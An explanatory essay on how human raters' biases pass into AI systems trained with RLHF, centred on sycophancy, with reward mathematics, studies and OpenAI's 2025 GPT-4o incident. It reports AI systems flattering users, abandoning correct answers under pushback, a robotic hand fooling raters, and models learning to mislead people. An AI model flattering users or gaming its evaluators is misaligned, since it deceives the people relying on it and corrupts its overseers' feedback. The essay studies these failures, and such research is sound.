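# Do AI systems trained on human goals and feedback inherit human cognitive failures?

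## What would it mean for an AI system to inherit a human failing?

Developers train chatbots and many other AI systems partly on human judgement. People called raters score or compare a system's outputs, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what the raters prefer. Suppose a rater believes that a certain diet cures migraine, and she is comparing two answers about it. One explains how thin the evidence is. The other agrees with her, fluently and with a few plausible details. She picks the one that agrees because it seems better informed to her. Many other raters make the same sort of choice on other subjects, and the trained system tends to tell people they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a system affirms a user's stated or implied view when that view is false or unsound.

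In one sense the system inherited her failing, since her weakness for agreeable answers shaped what it does. But she reasoned her way to a conclusion she liked, while the system may have no views about diets and may only have learned that agreement scores well. And if the answer had also contained a wrong figure that she overlooked, it would be odd to say that the system got the figure from her, even though it survived training because of her. So there are three smaller questions to answer: which human failings reach the trained system, how they reach it, and whether training weakens, preserves or worsens them.

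### How people tell a machine what they want

The oldest way to give a machine a goal is to write it as a formula, such as points in a game, and have the machine search for behaviour that raises the score. More recently, developers have written objectives in plain English, as lists of principles that a language model uses to grade outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. People can also demonstrate a task for the system to imitate. They can compare outputs, as the rater above did, which is often easier than demonstrating because many people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. They supply goals unintentionally when they click, because a recommendation feed counts clicks as evidence of what they want. And people who supervise AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or sending messages, approve or refuse individual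 steps, and developers can train on those decisions too.

Each of these is only a proxy for the goal. A click records what caught someone's attention, and a demonstration includes the demonstrator's bad habits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that preference data and written principles both move the difficulty into the specification, which may itself fail to capture what people meant.

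Most of the research on inherited failings concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into steps. Developers usually start with a base model that has already learnt to continue text from the web. The model produces answers, commonly two to the same prompt, and raters pick the better one. These comparisons are too few to cover every possible output, so the developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would approve of any given output. They then adjust the original model, now called the policy (a rule that gives each possible response a probability), so that its responses score well on the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting behaviour.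 Developers then repeat the process with fresh outputs. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the policy towards high-reward outputs and away from its starting behaviour.

The final step trains the policy on predictions of raters' approval rather than on direct feedback from raters, and approval is not the same thing as quality. The standard mathematical description assumes that a rater has a set of true desires and that her feedback reports them with random noise. Casper and colleagues use this description but warn that it departs from reality in several ways, some of which psychologists have studied for decades.

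### The failings in question

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants, by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. The standard review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but bias enters through which memories and rules they happen to draw on. They don't notice this selection, so the result feels objective to them.

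Kunda's evidence includes a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who gave people a boring task and then induced some of them to describe it to someone else as enjoyable, interesting and exciting. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who had only done the task rated it about −0.45, while those who had also praised it rated it 1.35. Their opinion had improved, but it was still far less favorable than their description, and Kunda takes this as a sign that real memories of the task limited the change. In a study that offers more direct evidence, she and two colleagues led people to think that introversion was desirable. These people were more likely to recall introverted memories of themselves first, and recalled them faster, than people who had been told the opposite.

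Critics in the 1970s argued that all such results could arise from people's prior expectations, without any motive. Kunda answers that in experiments like Festinger and Carlsmith's, opinions shift only when people are emotionally aroused and can't attribute the arousal to something else. Expectations alone would not explain that. The critics' argument is still relevant to machines, because a skewed pattern of answers doesn't by itself prove that a motive produced it.

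Tribalism means favouring one's own group, and judging claims by which group they come from or serve. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional experiment. Some saw how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Others saw figures about crime and a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers kept the numbers the same but swapped the column headings, so that the cream or the ban worked in half the versions and backfired in the other half.

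The table is easy to misread. In one version, more of the cream's users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better, so the cream seems to work. But there were more users to begin with, and the rate of improvement was higher without the cream. The correct answer requires comparing ratios, and when the subject was skin cream, people who scored high on a numeracy test were much more likely to get it right. When the subject was gun control, answers split along political lines and became less accurate, and the split was wider among the most numerate. Later researchers have not managed to reproduce that wider split, but many studies have supported the simpler finding that people judge evidence more favorably when it suits their side.

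The classic experiment on the limits of attention is Norman Mackworth's clock test, which he published in 1948 after work on why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. People sat alone for two hours watching a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

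Attention collapse here means the breakdown of careful checking under fatigue, monotony, haste or volume, so it covers more than Mackworth's effect. It is not an established technical term, and it is unrelated to the "attention" mechanism inside neural networks. Mackworth's clock test closely resembles a task described in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), though the stakes in that task are higher. An auditor watches a stream of AI activity that is nearly all fine and has to catch the rare failure. The test is less like the work of a rater comparing answers, who has something to decide on every item, so her lapses will more often come from boredom, deadlines or pay. Casper and colleagues point out that companies often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners.

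These failings also make each other worse. Kunda reports that time pressure increases several biases, and that people show less bias when they expect to justify their judgements. In one of those studies, they relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays, a task similar to a rater's. In related experiments on judgements of guilt and character, telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only when they were told before seeing the material.

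"Failing" may not always be the right word. Careful search takes effort, and someone who settles for a good-enough answer may be using that effort sensibly. Kahan and colleagues make a similar case for siding with one's group. They argue that an ordinary citizen's mistaken view of climate change has no practical effect, but she can lose her friends' trust by disagreeing with them about it. They add that very few factual questions become signs of group membership in this way. But a habit that serves the person who has it can still damage a training signal. A rater who skims to finish her shift may be acting reasonably, but the developers still receive ratings based on a hurried reading.

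### How a failing could get through

Copied bias is closest to inheritance in the ordinary sense, because the system's own reasoning shows the human pattern of error. If a language model reads the numbers in Kahan's table correctly when they are labelled as being about skin cream, but misreads the same numbers when they are labelled as being about gun control, even with no user in the conversation whose politics it could flatter, then the fault is in how it handles evidence. The most likely source would be the human writing it learnt from.

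With rewarded bias, a system acts in ways that biased raters reward, whether or not its own reasoning has the bias. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object in three dimensions, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learnt to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked the same in the images. The raters misjudged depth because they lacked a second camera angle. Training on their feedback produced a behaviour that no human had shown, even though nothing in the hand misjudged depth.

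A missed error is a fault that survives because the person checking didn't notice it. The fault itself may have nothing to do with human psychology. Casper and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people evaluated machine-written summaries and missed over half of the critical errors, even though they had unlimited time. Haste can't explain that result, so errors get past people not only through careless checking but also because some are hard to see.

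The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second camera would probably have fixed the problem with the robotic hand, but it would do nothing for a model that had learned partisan reasoning from its training text. The routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Casper and colleagues report that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and that the exact cause is unclear. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had described choosing raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, so it is reasonable to guess, though not established, that the bias was rewarded. The agreeable system in the opening example is also hard to classify. Base models show some sycophancy before any rater has compared their answers, and RLHF can amplify it, so both copying and reward may contribute.

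### Noise and systematic bias

Whether a rater's mistake matters depends a good deal on whether other raters make it too. Noise is error that varies at random and shrinks when many judgements are averaged. Systematic bias leans the same way across people or occasions, and averaging leaves it where it was. In symbols, suppose an answer has true quality $q$ and rater $i$ gives it the score

$$s_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

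where $b$ is a lean that all the raters share and $\varepsilon_i$ is that rater's own random error, with a typical size of $\sigma$. The average over $n$ independent raters is $q + b$ plus a leftover error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Take a ten-point scale, with $\sigma = 2$ and a shared lean of half a point in favour of confident-sounding answers. With four raters the leftover noise is about 1 point and hides the lean. With 400 it is about 0.1, and the lean makes up nearly all of the remaining error. Collecting more ratings has made the average more precise without making it any less biased.

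When a rater compares two answers, a bias that affects both equally, such as being generous to everything, cancels out and does no harm. Harmful biases depend on features that differ between the answers, such as confidence, length or agreement with the reader.

The make-up of the rater pool determines whether an error is systematic or closer to noise. Suppose half of the raters favour one party, half favour the other, and each prefers answers that suit her own side. Their leans roughly cancel, so each person's tribal bias becomes something like noise in the group. If most raters come from one side, the bias is systematic again. But even in the balanced pool, every rater rewards agreement with the person asking. If the training data contain any cue to what each rater believes, a policy can learn to agree with the asker without learning to favour either party. A developer could therefore test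 such a system for political lean, find none, and still have a system that tells people on each side what they want to hear.

Raters can also come to share an error because of how developers manage them. Casper and colleagues mention that when developers ask for text that satisfies certain constraints, raters may all drift towards evasive or empty answers. This can happen even if no individual rater prefers evasion, because they all have the same instructions.

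### What researchers disagree about

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that alignment, the job of getting AI systems to behave as people prefer, is largely a problem about people. Human judgement enters at every stage, because people choose training data, give preferences, audit finished systems and oversee them at work. They see this judgement as the current bottleneck, for five reasons. Human judgement is biased and shifts with context. People's values are plural and contested. Their attention and throughput are limited. They can reason only to a limited extent about what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual reasoning). And they can't verify work beyond their expertise.

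Motivated reasoning belongs with the biases, and attention collapse belongs with attention and throughput. Tribalism is harder to place because it is easy to confuse with contested values. Two raters can disagree about how much to value liberty without making an error, but they are making one if they read the same table differently because of their party.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and three others, adds some specific distortions: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, numbers they saw earlier pull their estimates closer, and they stop searching once they find an acceptable option. The proposal asserts that these biases distort the feedback used to train commercial AI systems, but concedes that researchers have rarely applied the literature on them to judgements of open-ended text. The biases are well established,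 but their size in real training data is much less certain.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues extend this worry to plans to have AI agents do the alignment research themselves. They argue that on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed, the research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

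In 2023, Casper and colleagues surveyed many of these problems and classified them in a way that is still useful. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if fully fixing it would require another method. The tractable problems include raters' harmful opinions and lapses of attention. The fundamental ones include tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate and the fact that people can be misled. On their account, the failings that sound worst in a psychology textbook are not the fundamental ones, though they acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

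The entry about misleading people suggests instead that training exploits human weaknesses more than it copies them. A reward model learns what people approve of, so a policy can gain reward from behaviour that looks good to them but isn't. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such behaviour, as it did with the robotic hand. On this view, the finished system needn't resemble a biased human. It could reason well about everything, including what raters fail to notice. The view also predicts that a small bias among raters can become a large one in the system's behaviour if training pushes hard enough, whereas simple copying would leave it about the same size.

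The more hopeful view is that machines can filter out human error. AISI treats this as a design problem and asks whether developers could get a cleaner signal by pooling many raters, giving more weight to confident judgements, or letting raters talk before they decide. Pooling will reduce noise, for the reason above. Weighting by confidence helps only where confident people are more often right, and motivated reasoners tend to feel quite confident.

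People and AI systems may also make different mistakes, in which case each could correct the other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) start from the bottleneck view (Voudouris is one of their senior authors) and write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". To measure how far the mistakes coincide, they put 3,957 questions from tasks such as fact-checking and spotting deception to committees of three human raters and to a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model. The committees got 62.5% right and the model 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%.

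Both were wrong on the remaining 22% of questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. So people and the model share more mistakes than chance would produce, though each could still have corrected the other on many questions. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both do badly, so the exact figures won't carry over to everyday use. The overlap also doesn't measure inheritance, because while some of it may come from training on human writing and ratings, some surely comes from questions that are hard for anybody.

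## How does a bias in people's ratings become a bias in the trained system?

Sycophancy is the bias that researchers have traced most closely from raters to trained systems, and they now have a mathematical account of how it is passed on. The account shows how a slight preference among raters for sycophantic answers can make the trained system strongly sycophantic. It also shows why training on ratings sometimes makes a system less sycophantic, which helps explain why researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from ratings.

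### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually turn raters' comparisons into reward scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$, it assumes that

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two answers' rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives about 62%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust the rewards it assigns until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

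The fitting doesn't account for why a rater chose an answer. If raters favor answers that agree with the user slightly more than they should, agreement gets a slightly higher reward, just as good spelling might. Mistakes from haste or fatigue also affect the rewards, but those with no consistent direction mostly shrink the differences in reward between answers.

### From rewards to behaviour

The developers then adjust the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard objective weighs reward against the penalty for drifting from the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model as it was before this step. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

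$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's, and it is zero if they haven't moved. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty for moving cheaper. (Some papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.)

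If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $Z_x(\beta)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training takes each answer's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The base policy agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement before training are 0.25. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% to 38%, which gives a reward gap of 0.5 between any agreeing answer and any correcting one. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$. At $\beta = 4$ the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.85, and the policy agrees about 65% of the time. At $\beta = 8$ the multiplier is about 55, and the policy agrees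 about 93% of the time.

The policy ends up favouring agreement so much more than the raters did because training can compound their odds, which were roughly 62/38, or $e^{0.5}$. Training multiplies the base policy's odds by the raters' odds once at $\beta = 1$ and four times at $\beta = 4$. The same compounding helps when raters lean the right way, as the last column shows.

| $\beta$ | Agreement rate if raters prefer agreement 62–38 | If they prefer it 56–44 | If they prefer correction 62–38 |
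|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 24% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% | 3% |
| 8 | 93% | 63% | 0.5% |

The example assumes that the reward model has learnt the raters' preferences perfectly and that training has found the exact optimum. Real answers also vary in quality, so some corrections would score higher than some agreeing answers. The starting figures are invented, and the values of $\beta$ only illustrate the pattern. Developers also tend to combine several reward signals, some of which may favour accuracy.

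### When training makes agreement more common

The example is a special case of a result that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Take any prompt in which the user states or implies a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the agreement rate by

$$\Pr_{\pi_\beta}(A=1) - \Pr_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

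Cov is the covariance over answers drawn from the base policy. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than the others. Since $Z_x(\beta)$ is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive and less common when it is negative. Averaging the right-hand side over many such prompts gives the overall change in sycophancy.

So the effect of raters' bias depends on the base policy as well as the reward, and a model that already gets the facts right reliably is partly protected. If the base policy never endorses the false belief, then $A$ never varies, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to amplify. A base policy that agreed with the false belief 1% of the time instead of 20% would reach only about 7% at $\beta = 4$.

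Because the formula contains $e^{\beta r}$ rather than the average reward, light and heavy training can push the agreement rate in opposite directions. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. The fawning answers pull the average reward for agreement slightly below the average for correction, so very light training makes agreement a little rarer. Heavier training removes the fawning answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common, raising the agreement rate from 20% before training to about 53% at $\beta = 4$. Heavier training can also favor correction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few corrections with very high rewards prevail once the training pressure is high enough.

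To connect this to the raters, they define labeler bias for a prompt as

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, each drawn at random from the base policy. That is, take the logarithm of the raters' odds of preferring the agreeing answer, and average it over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, $B(x)$ equals the gap in average reward, and a positive value means that light training will increase sycophancy. If the model describes them only roughly, this still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the misfit.

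Counting wins is not enough to find the bias. In the case with the fawning answers, agreeing answers win about 54% of comparisons, but $B(x)$ is about −0.1 because a large loss counts for more than a narrow win. Because $B(x)$ concerns agreement with whoever is asking, it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute.

Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it can feel kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they hold the same false belief. Shared false beliefs should distort ratings most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes systems more sycophantic than having someone else rate the answers, but they haven't tested it.

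Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through a method called best-of-N. The base policy writes $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward, so a larger $N$ means more optimisation pressure. The change in the agreement rate is then $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all $N$ answers are corrections. The agreement rate is $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 59% with four answers and 83% with eight. It would be just as high if raters had preferred agreement by 51% to 49%, because only the ranking of the answers matters. With more realistic rewards, where some corrections outrank some agreeing answers, such a small preference would raise the agreement rate much less.

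### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues turned sets of factual questions into prompts in which the user is mistaken. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and tentatively suggests that it can. In others, the user disputes an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. The proportion was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, so a bigger reward model doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself.

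They then sorted the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher, and applied best-of-N to a separate model. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

The 30–40% figure is harder to interpret than the direction of the change. The instruction to agree may also have made the answers more encouraging in tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. And a reward model may score the wrong answer highly because it lacks the information that muscle doesn't turn into fat, which could happen even if the raters who supplied its training data weren't biased.

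The same paper works out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, developers would subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer, with

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked example $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the raters' lean and leaves the agreement rate at 20%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, the result is the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

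Shapira and colleagues prove this but don't test it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Using such a penalty is difficult in practice because developers need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. An answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out, and training will tend to push the policy towards cases the detector gets wrong. The penalty also doesn't address the 20% that was there before. A more ambitious approach would be to model how raters err and infer what they want from their choices.

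### Evidence from real ratings

The early evidence that real raters lean towards agreement came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, that newer models have since replaced. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

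To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. All else being equal, no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

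A change of 6 points corresponds to a preference of 56% to 44%, so the 62% in the worked example is high for this dataset. But even a 56% preference would triple the agreement rate by the time $\beta$ reaches 8, as the table shows.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. This could happen if agreement went with higher reward on some kinds of prompt and lower reward on others. They then had the same reward model score answers after adding text in which the user asked for truthful ones. Best-of-N sampling selected more truthful answers with this request than without it. The reward model evidently contained information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

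The best-known failure outside the laboratory was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People who press those buttons are rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. OpenAI did not blame the buttons alone. Its "early assessment" was that several changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had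 been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. The memory feature had also increased sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more bluntly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is one company's account of its own mistake. It doesn't include a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data, so the incident fits the theory but doesn't confirm it.

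Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but their testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that tracked it. The company decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because, like the thumbs data, it measured approval.

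### How much comes from earlier stages of training

If preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should acquire most of it when developers train them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model gave up correct answers to maths and medical questions when challenged, how often it sided with the user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and how far its personal advice protected the user's self-image.

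Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After that stage, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged.

These results also show how sycophantic some recent models are. The finished versions scored 43% to 68% on giving up correct answers and 74% to 87% on the advice test. They sided with the user's opinion more than 90% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. But these models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading commercial systems of 2026.

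Still, this evidence doesn't rule out human preferences as a source of the bias. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models wrote a good part of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves. Raters' biases could therefore have come in earlier, through another company's model.

The preference data is also a problem, because for at least one of the three models, OLMo 3, it didn't come from human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model wrote the answer marked as better and a small model wrote the answer marked as worse. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. A small effect from such data is therefore weak evidence about the effect of human ratings.

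Blank and colleagues found a bigger effect on their own test, in which a user disputes a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yet a search of the preference data found only 11 examples (0.004% of the total) in which a user corrected a fact, and none of the replies was sycophantic.

The cause seems to have been a difference between the two models that wrote the answers. On the same test, the large one was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on just those pairs, it was sycophantic 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels to mark the small model's answers as better, the figure fell to 0.6%. The training method raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, so the trained model can pick up any consistent difference between their sources,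 even one that isn't visible in any single example. A machine that replaces biased raters could therefore introduce sycophancy itself.

Oddly, Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3 points for OLMo 3 at the same stage. Their pushback came in four escalating forms, and the model already scored about 60% before preference training, so the tests probably measure rather different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that much of the wider disagreement arises because researchers use one word for two behaviours.

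The study tested 13 versions of models from five families. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before the question, even base models shifted towards B. They shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Part of this shift came from mere suggestion, since a sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement. When the user disputed a model's answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model. In one family, this tendency had already appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training reduced it.

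On this evidence, human ratings are one of several sources of sycophancy, and perhaps not the largest in these open models. This fits the mathematics, in which training on ratings amplifies or suppresses agreement that the policy already shows. Having several sources makes sycophancy harder to fix, because a developer who removed every bias from the ratings could still have a policy that had learnt to agree from web text, example answers or another model.

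### How the bias returns to people

Systems can also pass biases back to people, as Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed in experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. In one experiment, people judged whether arrays of faces were on the whole more happy or more sad, and they leaned slightly towards "sad". A neural network trained on their judgements leaned further in the same direction. New participants who saw the network's judgements then drifted towards "sad" too, and did so more than people who had seen only other people's judgements.

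Nobody rated the network's answers, so imitation can enlarge a bias without any reward for it. Suppose people call an ambiguous array sad 53% of the time. A network that always gives the most likely answer will call it sad every time. The bias stays the same size only if the network also copies how often people give each answer.

The main experiments on sycophancy are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. Participants sought advice about conflicts with other people. Those who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Yang and colleagues cite other studies in which sycophantic models misled novices solving problems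 and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident.

People would understandably prefer answers that tell them they were right. Someone who has just heard this has little reason to doubt it, and the friend she might have apologised to isn't there to object. She rates the answer straight away, so her rating doesn't reflect any damage to the friendship, which comes later and falls partly on the friend.

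If developers train on such ratings, each round builds on the one before. In the worked example, training at $\beta = 4$ raised the agreement rate from 20% to 65%. If the developers trained that policy again with the same bias among raters, the rate would reach 93%, exactly as if they had trained once at $\beta = 8$. If users had meanwhile become more sure of themselves and preferred agreement by 70% to 30%, the second round would raise it to 98%. These figures are calculated, and none of these studies followed a chatbot and its users through repeated rounds of training, but the experiments support each step separately.

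### When users are right to want agreement

People often have good reasons to want agreement. A user who disputes an answer may have knowledge the model lacks, and someone who is grieving may want comfort more than an assessment. If raters reward agreeable or comforting answers, they may be accurately reporting what they value, and a developer who adjusted the ratings to correct for this would be overruling them.

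The definition of sycophancy covers only agreement with views that are false or unsound, but the tests are broader. In one prompt that Shapira and colleagues used, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct. The advice test counts emotional validation and indirectness as sycophantic, though either may be what a person needs. Siding with someone's position in philosophy isn't a mistake either. It does seem wrong for a model to agree with users who hold opposite positions, because then neither can learn anything from its agreement about who is right.

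The standard is clearer on factual questions, even though Sharma and colleagues call how far a model should defer "a nuanced question". A user's objection is evidence, so it should move an unsure model more than a confident one, and it should count for more if it comes with a reason or from a reliable source. Yao and colleagues found that most of the trained models didn't take their own confidence into account in this way. When a user named a different answer, the models gave up answers they had rated very probable almost as readily as answers they had barely favoured. Such a model isn't learning from the user, because its response hardly depends on how confident it was. No version they tested met their whole standard for handling disagreement, but each part was met by at least one version, so better behaviour looks achievable.

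The objection has more force when people want advice or support. Warmth is a reasonable thing to ask for, though a paper in *Nature* reported in April 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Still, an answer can acknowledge that a quarrel was painful and also point out that the user started it. A thumbs-up records how an answer struck her, and she might not stand by that rating if she knew the answer was flattery or was wrong. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that truthfulness is the quality people most often ask of AI.

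So the ratings combine something developers should respect with something they should discount. A penalty on all agreement would not separate the two, and it would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by proposing a penalty that applies only where the user's belief is false, but somebody has to judge which beliefs are false, and that judgement can be biased too.

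## What do haste, fatigue and limited attention do to human feedback?

Checking whether an answer is true takes time, and people who rate AI systems often have little of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that companies use feedback from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a judgement. A rater who can't check an answer still has to choose one, so she goes by what she can see at a glance, such as length, a confident tone, fluent prose or tidy formatting. Other hurried raters see the same things, so they tend to make similar mistakes, which developers can't average out by collecting more ratings.

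Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one. They have time to check in 40% of comparisons, and in those they pick the correct answer 90% of the time. If they choose at random in the other 60%, they pick the correct answer in 66% of all comparisons. If they instead pick the confident answer in 80% of the comparisons they don't have time to check, that figure falls to 48%.

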